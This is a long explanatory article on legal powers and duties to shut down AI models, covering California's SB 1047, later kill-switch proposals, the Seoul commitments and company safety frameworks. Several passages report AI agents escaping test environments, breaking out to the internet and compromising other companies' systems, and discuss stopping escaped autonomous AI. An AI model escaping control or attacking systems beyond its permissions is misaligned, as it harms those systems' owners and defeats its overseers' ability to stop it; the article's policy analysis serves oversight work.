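# Legal requirements and government powers to order a full shutdown of an AI model

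## What does it mean to shut down an AI model by law?

Shutting down an AI model by law means using a legal rule to make a company stop training the model, running it, or letting people use it. Three kinds of rules are relevant: duties on developers to be able to stop their models, promises by developers to hold back a dangerous model, and government powers to order a halt. In *The Law of Stop*, Perez (2026) reviewed forty national and international laws, technical standards and company policies on AI and found that only seven contained a binding requirement related to stopping.

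The person able to stop an AI system is often not the person entitled to stop it. An engineer at a cloud company may be able to stop a model with one command but have no right to do so, while a minister who has the right may not know where the servers are. This matters because a common reply to worries about dangerous AI is that somebody can just switch it off. That may be true in a given case, but it assumes that the same person has both the ability and the right.

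### Weights, copies and running models

An AI model of the kind these laws address is a very large file of numbers called weights. During training, a computer repeatedly adjusts the weights as it works through data, until the model turns inputs into useful outputs. Anyone with a copy of the file and enough computing power can run the model.

Inference means running a trained model to produce outputs. Deployment means making the model available to other people, usually through a website or a connection that lets other firms' software send it requests. Customers normally don't hold the weights themselves. Inference happens on servers that the developer owns or rents, so the developer can cut off a customer's access to the model.

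Companies often copy and alter AI models, and each copy, changed or not, is called a derivative. Drafters have to deal with derivatives because an order to shut down "the model" would achieve little if a nearly identical copy kept running. The *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), a California bill that the governor vetoed, counted as derivatives exact copies, copies combined with other software, and copies that had been fine-tuned, meaning trained somewhat further on extra data.

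An open-weight model is one whose developer has published the weights for anyone to download. The developer does not control the downloaded copies. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes the International AI Safety Report's statement that nobody can roll back all the copies that already exist.

Several of the laws apply only to frontier models, the most capable models of their time. Drafters usually identify these by the amount or cost of the computing used to train them. A model above a law's threshold is a "covered model" under that law. Each law has its own threshold, so a model may be covered by one law and not by another.

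Many products now wrap a model in an agent, a program that calls the model repeatedly and acts on its answers. As Perez points out, a model told to send an email only produces a request; the program that holds the email account sends the message. Stopping the model therefore may not stop everything it has set in motion, because the program may still carry out requests it has already received.

### What an order could demand

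Suppose a company called Marlow runs a model on rented servers. Forty million people use it through a website, two thousand firms have built it into their own software, and a hospital chain uses a version fine-tuned on medical notes. Marlow is also training a successor. Two years ago it published the weights of an earlier model.

An order to stop training would halt work on the successor without affecting customers. Under an order to stop inference, training could continue, but the current model would become unavailable to the website, the two thousand firms and, if the order covered derivatives, the hospitals. SB 1047 used the term "full shutdown" to mean halting the training, the model and every derivative that the developer controlled. This would not have covered copies of Marlow's older, published model on other people's machines, as the *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* makes clear.

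An order to cut off users does not require a company to stop inference. Marlow could lock out every customer and still let its own staff and agents run the model, and internal use can also cause harm. According to Perez, about 1,200 OpenAI agents in an internal test found a way to communicate and broke out to the open internet in July 2026, and 700 of them compromised the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. An order to suspend customer access would not have stopped these agents, because OpenAI was running them internally.

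An order can also be much narrower than a full shutdown. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill introduced in the US House of Representatives on 23 July 2026, lists suspending a single account, a single user or a "use pattern", which for Marlow might mean all requests to find security holes in software. Officials writing the detailed rules would also have to consider milder steps, such as slowing the model down, disabling one capability, or moving the hospitals to an earlier version. But a narrow order works only if the company can tell its users apart. In June 2026, when the US government barred foreign nationals from two of Anthropic's models, the company could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew the models from everyone.

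After any of these steps, the file containing the weights still exists, and Marlow could start the model again. An order might require the company to keep the file, so that investigators can find out what went wrong and the service can resume later. The House bill would require a company under an emergency order to preserve both the weights and the telemetry, the automatic records of how the system has been running. An order might instead require Marlow to destroy the file. The US Federal Trade Commission ordered something similar in 2021, when it required Everalbum, a photo-app company that had trained face recognition on users' pictures without proper consent, to delete the resulting models as well as the face data. Perez notes that an outsider cannot readily confirm deletion. Weights can be copied quickly, and the Everalbum order relied on the company's own sworn statement.

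### Three kinds of rule

A shutdown capability requirement is a legal duty on a company to be technically able to stop its model. SB 1047 would have imposed this duty on developers before they began training. The European Union's AI Act requires "high-risk" systems to have a stop button or a similar procedure. Such a requirement does not itself determine who may use the capability. On Perez's reading of the AI Act, the button is for the person overseeing the system at the firm that uses it, and no public authority may press it. Some statutes also require the company to shut down its model in certain circumstances, but this duty does not empower officials to order a shutdown.

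A promise not to deploy is a company's commitment to hold a model back if its risks exceed a certain threshold. Developers made such promises at a 2024 summit in Seoul, and several have written them into their own policies. OpenAI's policy commits it to halt further development at a "Critical" level of capability until it has specified adequate safeguards. These commitments apply to future releases or further training. Perez found nothing in the frontier developers' frameworks about halting a model that is already running.

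A shutdown power is a public authority's legal power to order that a model stop. For example, under Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence, in force since March 2026, state agencies may require a company to suspend or recall a system after a serious incident. The law also requires developers and providers to repair, suspend or recall the system without waiting for an order.

A country that has one of these three is not partway to having the others, as Marlow's case shows. If Marlow has a perfect off switch but no official has the power to order a shutdown, a regulator who sees the model doing harm can only ask the company to shut it down. With that power but no switch at Marlow, the regulator can issue an order, but the company cannot comply, or can comply only by stopping far more than anyone wanted. South Korean law has a gap of this kind, because officials may require a company to activate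 an emergency shutdown, but the responsible minister can only recommend that companies build one. As for the promise, Marlow could keep it, judge the risks acceptable, release the model, and discover the danger a month later, when the promise no longer applies.

The House bill would create both a capability requirement and a shutdown power. This combination is less common than the term "kill switch laws" suggests. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026), an explainer for policymakers, describes proposals that would require a kill switch and notes that only some would also let officials order its use.

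Perez tried to count how often AI systems go unstopped because of a gap in the law and how often because of a gap in the technology. Two language models from rival companies coded about 1,400 entries in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms, and Perez resolved the hard disagreements. Of the 1,213 incidents that stayed in the analysis, 972 had ended without anyone stopping the system. In 340 of those, a stop was available but nobody used it. In the other 632, a stop was possible in principle but absent. The gap was legal in 506 of these cases and technical in 126, so usually the means to stop the system existed but no one had authority to require its use.

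The split is less clear than it looks in the figures. The two coders agreed only about 60 percent of the time on whether a stop had been feasible, and the coding rules counted harms from deepfakes and similar content as legal gaps, which another reader might have classed as technical. The pattern also reverses for systems acting on their own. In 30 of the 35 such cases where a stop was feasible but not in place, the technology was missing. So although the most common problem is that nobody is responsible for using a stop that exists, the technology itself is more often missing in the case that worries people most, an autonomous system that has escaped control, though this finding rests on a small sample.

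Even cutting the power to an AI model raises both practical and legal problems. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) treats shutting down an AI system confined to data centres as fairly straightforward technically, but someone has to find the right hardware first. In *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) concluded that neither federal nor state officials in the United States could lawfully cut the electricity to an escaped system quickly. If the companies involved would not act voluntarily, the realistic option would be to go to court.

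### Five questions to ask of a shutdown power

Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, argue that current proposals leave it unclear who can order a shutdown, what gets shut off and when that is justified. Any shutdown power also raises the questions of whom the order binds and how anyone can challenge it. Aviation has had longer to work out its answers. In March 2019, after two crashes, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grounded the Boeing 737 MAX, a case that Perez uses as a model of an emergency halt.

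Shutdown laws can differ in what triggers the power. The FAA acted within days of the second crash, on preliminary evidence and before anyone had established the cause. A law on AI might allow an order only after deaths or large losses, or when there is a credible risk of them, or whenever a company has broken a safety duty. It also matters who judges whether the trigger has occurred. Perez found that many AI rules leave this to the regulated company, so a company that sees no danger has no duty to stop.

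The 737 MAX was grounded by a specialist agency that already supervised the manufacturer. For an AI model, the decision could fall to a minister, a regulator or a judge, and which of them has the power largely determines how fast the order comes and how well the person signing it understands the system.

The grounding order bound US operators everywhere and everyone else in US airspace. With AI, the obvious addressee is the developer, but Feldgoise and colleagues stress that someone else may have technical control over a given switch. The cloud company that rents servers to Marlow can turn them off, and the hospital chain can disconnect its own software. An order addressed to Marlow alone does not oblige either of them to act.

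Besides the measures above, the order can set out how the halt ends. The FAA let aircraft already in the air finish their flights, and in November 2020 it lifted the ban on condition that each aircraft receive specified corrections before flying again. None of the forty AI instruments in Perez's survey fully specifies when a stopped system may resume.

Three legal terms matter to how the order is reviewed. Judicial review is a court's examination of whether an official had the power to make a decision and used it lawfully. A stay suspends an order while someone challenges it. An injunction is a court's command to do something or stop doing it. Regulators' emergency orders typically take effect at once, and a judge reviews them only afterwards, if at all. Whether a company can get a stay can therefore matter more to it than whether it would eventually win. Marlow could lose its customers during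 the months the case takes, even if it is right on every point of law.

SB 1047 would have let California's attorney general ask a court for an injunction against a developer, and a company can also seek one against the government. Oil-service companies did so in 2010, when the US Interior Department imposed a six-month moratorium on deepwater drilling after the Deepwater Horizon blowout. A district court blocked the moratorium. The department withdrew it and issued a second one with the same effect. An appeals court later held that this was not contempt, because the injunction had covered only the first moratorium.

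## What would California's SB 1047 have required, and what became law afterwards?

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, wrote SB 1047. The California legislature passed it at the end of August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later. It never took effect, but its drafters had to define legally what shutting down a model means, and California officials returned to the idea in 2026.

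### What the developer had to be able to stop

The version of *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) that the legislature passed defined a full shutdown as the "cessation of operation" of a covered model's training, and of the model and its derivatives where the developer controlled them. The definition did not require the developer to delete the weights.

The bill did not define "control". Most cases would be easy for Marlow, the invented company of the previous section, because it runs the model on rented servers and can stop it there. But suppose Marlow had licensed the weights to the hospital chain to run in its own data centre, under a contract that let Marlow withdraw the licence. Marlow could then tell the hospital chain to stop running the model but could not shut it down itself. A court would have had to decide whether that contractual right amounted to control.

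SB 1047 would have required developers to "implement the capability to promptly enact a full shutdown" before they began to train a covered model. The capability would have had to work on partly trained models as well as finished ones. The bill did not define "promptly" in minutes or hours.

A developer carrying out a shutdown would also have had to take into account, "as appropriate", the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure. The bill defined this as assets and networks whose loss would have a debilitating effect on security, the economy, public health or safety in the state. If the hospital chain's emergency rooms had come to depend on the software, Marlow would have had to consider that before cutting it off, but would not have had to give notice, supply a substitute or keep the hospital's copy running. The duty was weak, perhaps deliberately, since a strong one would have given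 a company a legal reason to leave a dangerous model on.

### When the developer had to stop it

SB 1047 would mostly have let developers decide when to shut down a model. Each developer would have had to write a safety and security protocol describing in detail "the conditions under which a developer would enact a full shutdown". It would also have had to publish a redacted copy, show the attorney general the full version on request, review the protocol every year and put senior staff in charge of carrying it out.

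The developer would also have had to ensure that the protocol was "implemented as written". If Marlow's protocol promised a full shutdown whenever the model copied itself to an outside server, and Marlow left the model running afterwards, it would have broken the law. But developers would have chosen such conditions themselves, so a company could have committed itself to less by writing a narrower one, provided the protocol as a whole met the company's duty of reasonable care.

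A separate rule did not depend on the company's own wording. A developer could not use a covered model, or make it available to the public, if there was an unreasonable risk that it would cause or materially enable a "critical harm". The bill's list of critical harms included

- the creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon that results in mass casualties;
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure;
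- the same scale of harm from a model acting with limited human oversight, where the conduct would be a serious crime if a person did it.

Other grave harms of comparable severity counted too. Harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere did not.

The ban on use covered models already on the market, so a developer that discovered an unreasonable risk a month after release would have had to withdraw the model or reduce the risk. It also covered a company's own use of its model, for instance to write its software. It did not cover use "exclusively related to the training or reasonable evaluation" of the model. In a case like OpenAI's in July 2026, when agents escaped from an internal test, the ban would not have applied if the test counted as reasonable evaluation, and the attorney general would have had to rely on the general duties of care and security. The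 same limit would have applied to Marlow's half-trained successor, because it was still in training. The bill would have required Marlow to be able to halt the training, but only Marlow's own protocol would have determined when it had to.

### Which models the bill covered

The bill covered a model if its training used more than 10^26 operations (single steps of arithmetic) and that computing cost more than $100 million at market prices. The developer estimated the cost, and the estimate had to be reasonable. The bill also covered a model made by fine-tuning a covered model if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. Whoever did the fine-tuning then became a developer with all the duties above.

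From 2027, California's Government Operations Agency would have set the number of operations by regulation. It could not have changed the dollar amounts, which rose only with inflation, and over time these would probably have been the main factor in which models the bill covered. At a price of one dollar per 10^18 operations, a training run of 10^26 operations costs $100 million. If computing becomes four times cheaper, the same run costs $25 million and is no longer covered, and a developer could use almost 4 × 10^26 operations before reaching the $100 million threshold. The bill would therefore have covered the most expensive models of each year, but not new models that only matched earlier frontier models and had become cheap to train.

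Read literally, the bill's definition of a derivative included a copy fine-tuned with no more than 3 × 10^25 operations only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million. Unless it qualified separately as a copy "combined with other software", a hospital version that Marlow tuned on medical notes for $50,000 would have fallen outside the definition, and a full shutdown need not have included it. This looks like a drafting error, since it leaves out nearly all the fine-tuned copies that companies make.

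### The second switch, at the data centre

SB 1047 would also have placed a duty, parallel to the one on developers, on anyone operating a "computing cluster". The bill defined this as a set of machines that could be used for training AI, were linked by a network of over 100 gigabits per second, and had a theoretical maximum speed of at least 10^20 operations per second. A cluster running at 10^20 operations per second would perform 10^26 operations in a million seconds, or about eleven and a half days. Real training runs are slower than the theoretical maximum, so the smallest cluster under the bill would have needed weeks to train the smallest covered model.

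When a customer used enough computing power to train a covered model, the bill would have required the operator to have procedures for identifying the customer, recording how they paid and assessing whether they meant to train such a model. An analysis for a California Assembly committee compared this to the "know your customer" rules that banks follow. The operator would also have had to be able to promptly shut down "any resources being used to train or operate models under the customer's control".

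The operator's duty was broader than the developer's in one respect, because it applied to any model that such a customer was training or running on the operator's machines, covered or not. It also gave the ability to shut down a model to a company that had not built it and might have less to lose by stopping it. But the bill did not specify when the operator should do so or who could order it to. It also did not repeat the instruction to consider critical infrastructure, although an operator cutting power to a customer's machines would usually know less than the developer about who depended on them. Operators may also have trouble finding the right machines in time.

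### Copies that the developer had given away

The hardest dispute about the shutdown clause concerned open-weight models. As introduced in February 2024, the bill defined a full shutdown as stopping a covered model, including all copies and derivative models, on computers in the custody, control or possession of "a person", without specifying that the person had to be the developer. Supporters of open-weight release objected that no company could promise to shut down every copy of a model whose weights it had published. If the law required developers to have this ability before training began, a company that planned to publish its model could not lawfully start training it.

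Supporters of the clause could answer that a model nobody can stop is more dangerous than one somebody can, so a shutdown law should not exempt models that can no longer be recalled. The objection is still strong, because a duty that nobody can fulfil is in effect a ban, and a legislature that wants to ban the publication of large models should do so openly and defend its decision.

The final text met the objection by limiting the shutdown duty to what was "controlled by a developer", so a company could publish its weights and still comply. Oddly, this meant that a company that gave its model to everyone had to be able to shut down less than one that kept the model to itself, because the duty didn't cover copies that had left the developer's control.

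Other parts of the bill partly made up for this by setting requirements for release. The ban on making a model available where it posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm applied to published weights too. Developers would also have had to test whether derivatives posed such a risk and describe how their tests addressed later modifications, including the removal of safeguards. The amendment made the shutdown clause workable by excluding the case in which a shutdown would be hardest. For open-weight models, the bill therefore relied on a decision before release and had no remedy for stopping copies if that decision was wrong.

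The exemption from the shutdown duty also changed between drafts, though this got less attention. *SB1047 California Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a marked-up version from about April 2024, let a developer qualify for a "limited duty exemption" if it could reasonably exclude the possibility that its model had, or might come close to having, a hazardous capability. The developer had to leave a margin for safety and allow for what others might do to the model after training. Developers could sometimes judge a model before any training, and the duty to be able to shut it down lasted only until it qualified.

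The April draft exempted models that their developers had judged safe. The Assembly committee proposed removing this exemption, and the final text had none, so every covered model would have needed a shutdown capability. This seems the better design, because a shutdown capability is mainly useful when the developer's judgment was wrong.

### Could an official have ordered a shutdown?

Under SB 1047, only a judge could have ordered a company to shut down its model, and only after the attorney general sued over a violation. Besides such an injunction, the attorney general could have asked for a declaratory judgment, damages or any other relief the court thought appropriate.

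The bill would also have set up a nine-member Board of Frontier Models, with seats for experts in AI safety, weapons and cybersecurity and one for a member of the open-source community. The Government Operations Agency would have written regulations, such as the updated thresholds, for the board to approve. Neither body would have had authority over any particular model.

Suppose Marlow learned on a Monday that its model had begun to act on its own in a way that raised the risk of a critical harm. Marlow would have had 72 hours to report the incident, so the attorney general might have heard on Thursday, or earlier if an employee reported it under the bill's whistleblower protections. The attorney general could then have asked for the unredacted protocol, compared it with what Marlow was doing, drafted a complaint and gone to court for an emergency order. A judge can act within a day if necessary,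 but would have needed evidence of a violation, not just of danger, and Marlow would have held the most useful evidence.

For a first violation, SB 1047 would have allowed a fine of up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and for later violations up to 30 percent. If that computing power cost $100 million, the maximum fines would have been $10 million and $30 million. These fines would have applied only where the violation caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or posed an imminent risk to public safety. A developer that had never built an off switch, and whose model had so far done no harm, might have faced an injunction but no such fine.

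The bill would have capped penalties for cluster operators at $50,000 for a first violation and $100,000 for each later one, up to $10 million in total for related violations. A large cloud company could have treated $50,000 as a minor expense. The attorney general could have sued an operator for lacking the ability to shut down a customer's machines, but the bill gave no clear ground for suing one that could shut them down but chose not to.

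The duties on developers also would not have applied where they strictly conflicted with a company's contract with a federal agency. Even if the bill had become law, California might therefore have been unable to enforce some of these duties for a model used by the US military.

### The veto

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. His main objection was that it selected models by size and cost. He argued that smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous, so the bill could give the public a false sense of security. He also objected that it ignored whether a system worked in a high-risk setting or handled critical decisions, and so would impose strict standards on a large model doing basic tasks.

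Newsom agreed that the state needed safety protocols and should not wait for a catastrophe. Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Orders California Agencies to Develop New AI Safety Plans* (2026), a reprint of a CalMatters report, quotes his warning about "curtailing the very innovation that fuels advancement in favor of the public good". The shutdown clause failed because he vetoed the whole bill. His veto message did not argue that a shutdown capability was unworkable or that the state should not require one.

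On the day of the veto, the Governor of California (2024) announced that leading experts would help the state develop "workable guardrails" based on evidence about what frontier models can do. The resulting study, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), set out general principles under the motto "trust but verify". It took no position on any particular bill and did not address the debate over requiring a kill switch.

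### What became law

Wiener tried again in 2025 with a narrower bill, SB 53, which Newsom signed. The law requires large developers to publish a framework explaining how they assess catastrophic risk and manage safety incidents, and to report critical safety incidents to the state. According to Lost Coast Outpost's reprint, a risk is catastrophic if the incident would kill at least 50 people, involve chemical or biological weapons, or cause more than $1 billion in losses through theft or damage. The article describes the law as a compromise that requires transparency instead of imposing regulatory control.

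While SB 53 was before the Assembly, a committee amendment would have required developers to disclose whether they retained the ability to shut down a model. This was far less than SB 1047 had demanded, since a company could have complied by stating that it had no such ability. The amendment did not become law. SB 53 as enacted requires a framework to cover matters such as risk thresholds, the security of unreleased weights and the response to critical incidents, but not shutdown.

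SB 53 can still affect a shutdown indirectly. The attorney general may seek a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, including when a large developer fails to follow its own published framework. If Marlow's framework says it will suspend a model under certain conditions and Marlow then fails to do so, the state can sue for that penalty. Without that commitment, the state has no shutdown promise to enforce under SB 53. A $1 million penalty is also small compared with the income from a model with forty million users.

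New York and Illinois have passed similar laws. New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, also requires developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. It does not require them to build an off switch or empower officials to order a shutdown. The states that legislated after the veto adopted SB 1047's requirement that companies publish their safety plans, but not its requirement that they be able to shut a model down.

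### California returns to the switch

By September 2026 Newsom had changed his position. AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had broken out of test environments and attacked other companies' systems, and a researcher had resigned from Anthropic, warning that the technology could kill everyone. Kuang (2026), in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*, described the governor's response as reviving parts of the bill he had vetoed, including the kill switch.

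The Governor of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), dated 18 September, directed the Government Operations Agency to submit recommendations by 16 November on the "technical feasibility and potential efficacy" of several changes to state law. One was to require a kill switch for frontier models, with ongoing checks by an independent organisation that it works. The order placed no duty on any developer and gave no official the power to stop a model, although some news accounts gave the impression that California had imposed a shutdown requirement that month.

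Continuing checks are new compared with SB 1047, which would have had auditors examine a developer's compliance once a year. A shutdown procedure may stop working between annual audits because engineers have moved the model to other data centres or connected it to new software. Earlier that month Newsom had signed SB 813, on independent verification organisations, and AB 1405, on a register of AI auditors. These laws could supply the inspectors, but neither requires a company to use them.

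In September, Newsom asked about requiring companies to have a shutdown capability. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order* (2026) likewise described a proposal for companies to develop an emergency shutoff. The recommendations released on 18 November went further. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), companies would have to develop verified protocols for shutting down their models, and the state would gain authority to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. The state could also cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input.

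Newsom's proposed AI kill switch would give the state a shutdown power that SB 1047 lacked. Under the 2024 bill, the attorney general would have had to persuade a judge that a developer had broken the law. The new proposal would let the state order a shutdown itself in an emergency, even if the company had followed every rule. *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the power would apply when companies refuse to contain systems that have gone wrong. The company would get the first chance to act, which makes sense as long as its engineers know the system best, but loses time if they are slow to admit that they have lost control.

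The governor's list of proposals does not specify which official would sign the order, what would count as an emergency, or how the order could be challenged in court. A bill would have to settle all three, and most of the disagreement is likely to be about them.

A California order could have effects far outside the state. According to Newsom's executive order, 32 of the world's top 50 private AI companies are based there, and a company that stops running a model stops it for customers everywhere. For the same reason, the proposal will meet resistance in Washington. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, describes the Trump administration's efforts to remove regulation it considers a burden on AI. Congress could also override whatever California enacts.

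The recommendations are not yet law. Newsom leaves office in January 2027, and his elected successor, Xavier Becerra, has pledged to move quickly on legislation then, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). Even if the legislature moves quickly, it would have to wait for the inspectors, because the September order gives the Government Operations Agency until 1 May 2027 just to publish the criteria that an independent verification organisation must meet.

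## What did AI companies promise at the 2024 Seoul summit?

In May 2024, sixteen AI companies promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below a set limit. The British and South Korean governments secured this voluntary promise, called the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and announced it at a summit in Seoul.

The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, a press release of 21 May, lists 16 companies. Nine were American: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. The other seven were Cohere from Canada, Mistral AI from France, Naver and Samsung Electronics from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu AI from China. Four more joined in February 2025: Nvidia and Magic from the United States, and MiniMax and 01.AI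 from China (MLex, 2025).

### How the promise works

AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an archived copy of the text, contains eight commitments. In the first, companies promise to assess the risks of their frontier models throughout the models' life, including before release and, "as appropriate", before and during training. The second is to set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless reduced, explain how they chose them, and give examples of situations that would cross them. The third is to describe how they will keep risks below the thresholds, such as by changing how a model behaves or protecting unreleased weights from theft.

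The fourth commitment covers a model that reaches a threshold anyway. The company must have a process for continuing to develop and deploy the model only if it judges that the remaining risk would stay below the threshold. "In the extreme", if no measures can achieve this, it promises "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls rules like this "if-then commitments". They tie a response to a capability the company has defined in advance.

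The other four commitments are to keep improving these methods, give staff the responsibility and resources to apply them, tell the public about their progress, and explain how outsiders are involved. Each signatory also promised to publish a safety framework setting out its own version of these commitments before the next summit, held in France in February 2025.

Suppose Marlow signs, and sets a threshold at a model that can break into a well-defended company network without human help. Its new model can do this. Marlow trains it to refuse hacking requests and adds software to catch customers who get round the refusals. If Marlow's managers conclude that the remaining risk is below the threshold, they can release the model without breaking the promise. If they think better safeguards might work, they must delay the release until they have them. They must give up the model altogether only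 if they conclude that no safeguards would be enough.

### Who decides that a model is too dangerous?

Marlow's managers made every decision in that example, and the Seoul text allows this. Companies set the thresholds, with input from "trusted actors" that include their home governments "as appropriate", and companies judge whether a model has crossed one. A government may be asked for its opinion, but it has no vote and no right to see the test results. Tech Policy Press' *How to Say No to the Next AI Release* objects that private companies should not be the only ones deciding what is safe enough, because these risks fall on everybody. A company sees the test results before anyone else, which is a reason to let it judge first, but it also loses revenue if it decides a model is not safe enough.

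The Seoul text says that it should be possible to tell whether a model has crossed a threshold. Precise thresholds would at least let outsiders check the company's judgment, but few frameworks have them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), a review by the nonprofit SaferAI, found no company that stated what probability of severe harm it would accept. By OpenAI's definition, harm is severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if it costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. Even with all of OpenAI's test results, an outsider could not tell from this definition whether OpenAI would consider a one-in-a-thousand chance of such harm too high.

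A company can also change a threshold after a model has passed it. xAI's draft framework of February 2025 set specific capability thresholds. In July, xAI released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's thresholds in tests of hacking ability, and in August it published a final framework without those thresholds. The review does not establish that Grok 4 was the reason, but the Seoul text would not have stopped xAI from removing them for that reason, provided it explained the change publicly.

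### Does the promise cover a model already on the market?

The Seoul text never mentions withdrawing, recalling or switching off a model. The promise "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" most naturally applies to a model or system that the company hasn't released yet.

The promise could also be read more broadly. The duty to assess risk covers a model's whole life, and companies are supposed to monitor how close a model is to a threshold. If Marlow finds a year after release that its model has crossed one, it must follow a process under which it will "further develop and deploy" the model only if the risk stays below the threshold. Running the model for forty million people every day is arguably deploying it. Yoshua Bengio, the AI researcher who led an international scientific report on AI safety, seems to have read the promise this way, because in the UK government's press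 release he welcomed the companies' commitment to "halt their models" where the risks are extreme, until they can make them safe.

The definition of frontier AI creates another gap. It covers models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models", so a model may fall outside the definition as competitors overtake it. This could happen to Marlow's model even if it could still do as much damage as on the day of its release.

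The companies' own frameworks are not much clearer. Perez found nothing in them about halting a running model, but Stelling and colleagues quote a partial exception from xAI, which wrote that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" if the risks are "material and unjustifiable". This does not commit xAI to a shutdown. Anthropic's 2025 policy mentioned withdrawal as a last resort. OpenAI's framework did not address it.

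### What the signatories did

By March 2025, a month after the deadline, twelve companies had published frameworks, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). METR is a nonprofit that tests AI models and tracks these documents. The paper's December edition listed the same twelve: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI.

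Eight of the twenty signatories had not done what they promised. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a web page that tracks the frameworks, lists six as having published nothing, including all three Chinese signatories: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. IBM had summarised its existing AI governance without a framework for severe risks, and Samsung's framework covered only AI that runs on its devices. DeepSeek and Alibaba, two other large Chinese developers, had not signed the commitments. The commitments contain no penalty for missing the deadline.

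Stelling and colleagues assessed the twelve published frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They rated each framework from 0 to 100 percent on every criterion, with lower marks for "we may" than for "we will", and took a weighted average. Anthropic scored highest with 34 percent. OpenAI scored 33, Google DeepMind 20 and Cohere, the lowest, 8. The median was 18. A company that copied its competitors' best passage on each criterion would have scored 54, so companies could have written much stronger frameworks without inventing anything new.

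The Seoul promise required much less than the 65 criteria, so these scores do not measure how far the companies kept it. The reviewers also judged only the text of the frameworks, which would underrate a careful company that publishes little and overrate a careless one that writes well. Other reviewers rank the companies differently. Meta scored 21 percent here, slightly above Google DeepMind, but AI Lab Watch, which looks at companies' wider conduct, gave Meta 5 percent and Google DeepMind 20 percent.

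One criterion was whether the company had a clear policy of pausing development if its safeguards proved insufficient. OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and xAI scored 50 percent, and the other eight companies scored 25 percent or less. Meta committed clearly to stopping, but only for a model that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe. Under that wording, a Meta model that could help someone build a weapon would not count if a competitor's model could already do the same.

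### What the leading companies now say about halting

Anthropic once had the best-known promise to pause. In its first policy, in 2023, Anthropic wrote that its system of safety levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if its safety measures fell behind its models, according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards.

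In February 2026 Anthropic dropped this commitment. An executive quoted in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* said unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". The current policy, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), argues that if one developer pauses and the others don't, those with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful developer loses its ability to do safety research on the newest models.

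Anthropic now promises to delay in two situations, both involving a "highly capable" model. This roughly means a model that could replace all of Anthropic's own researchers and engineers at a competitive cost, or one that comes with a doubling in the speed of AI progress. In the first situation, Anthropic has or will soon have such a model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It will then delay as needed until it can argue strongly that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. In the second, Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures. It will then delay until its own measures are at least as good.

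Neither promise applies if a careless competitor is close behind, which is when the pressure to keep going would be greatest. In that case, Anthropic says only that it would "strongly consider" pausing. The chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy normally make the decision. If a decision to go ahead depends heavily on the argument that competitors' models are dangerous anyway, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must also approve the risk report.

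People still dispute whether Anthropic broke a promise. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outsiders who follow the company think it did. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one participant recalled Anthropic employees saying more than a dozen times that the policy was binding. The Seoul commitments make no exception for what competitors do, and going ahead when risks exceed an intolerable threshold would contradict them. But they also say that companies' "approaches (as detailed in paragraphs I-VIII)" may evolve if the companies publish their reasons. Read literally, this lets a company revise even the promise not to deploy, which is in paragraph IV, and Anthropic did publish its reasons.

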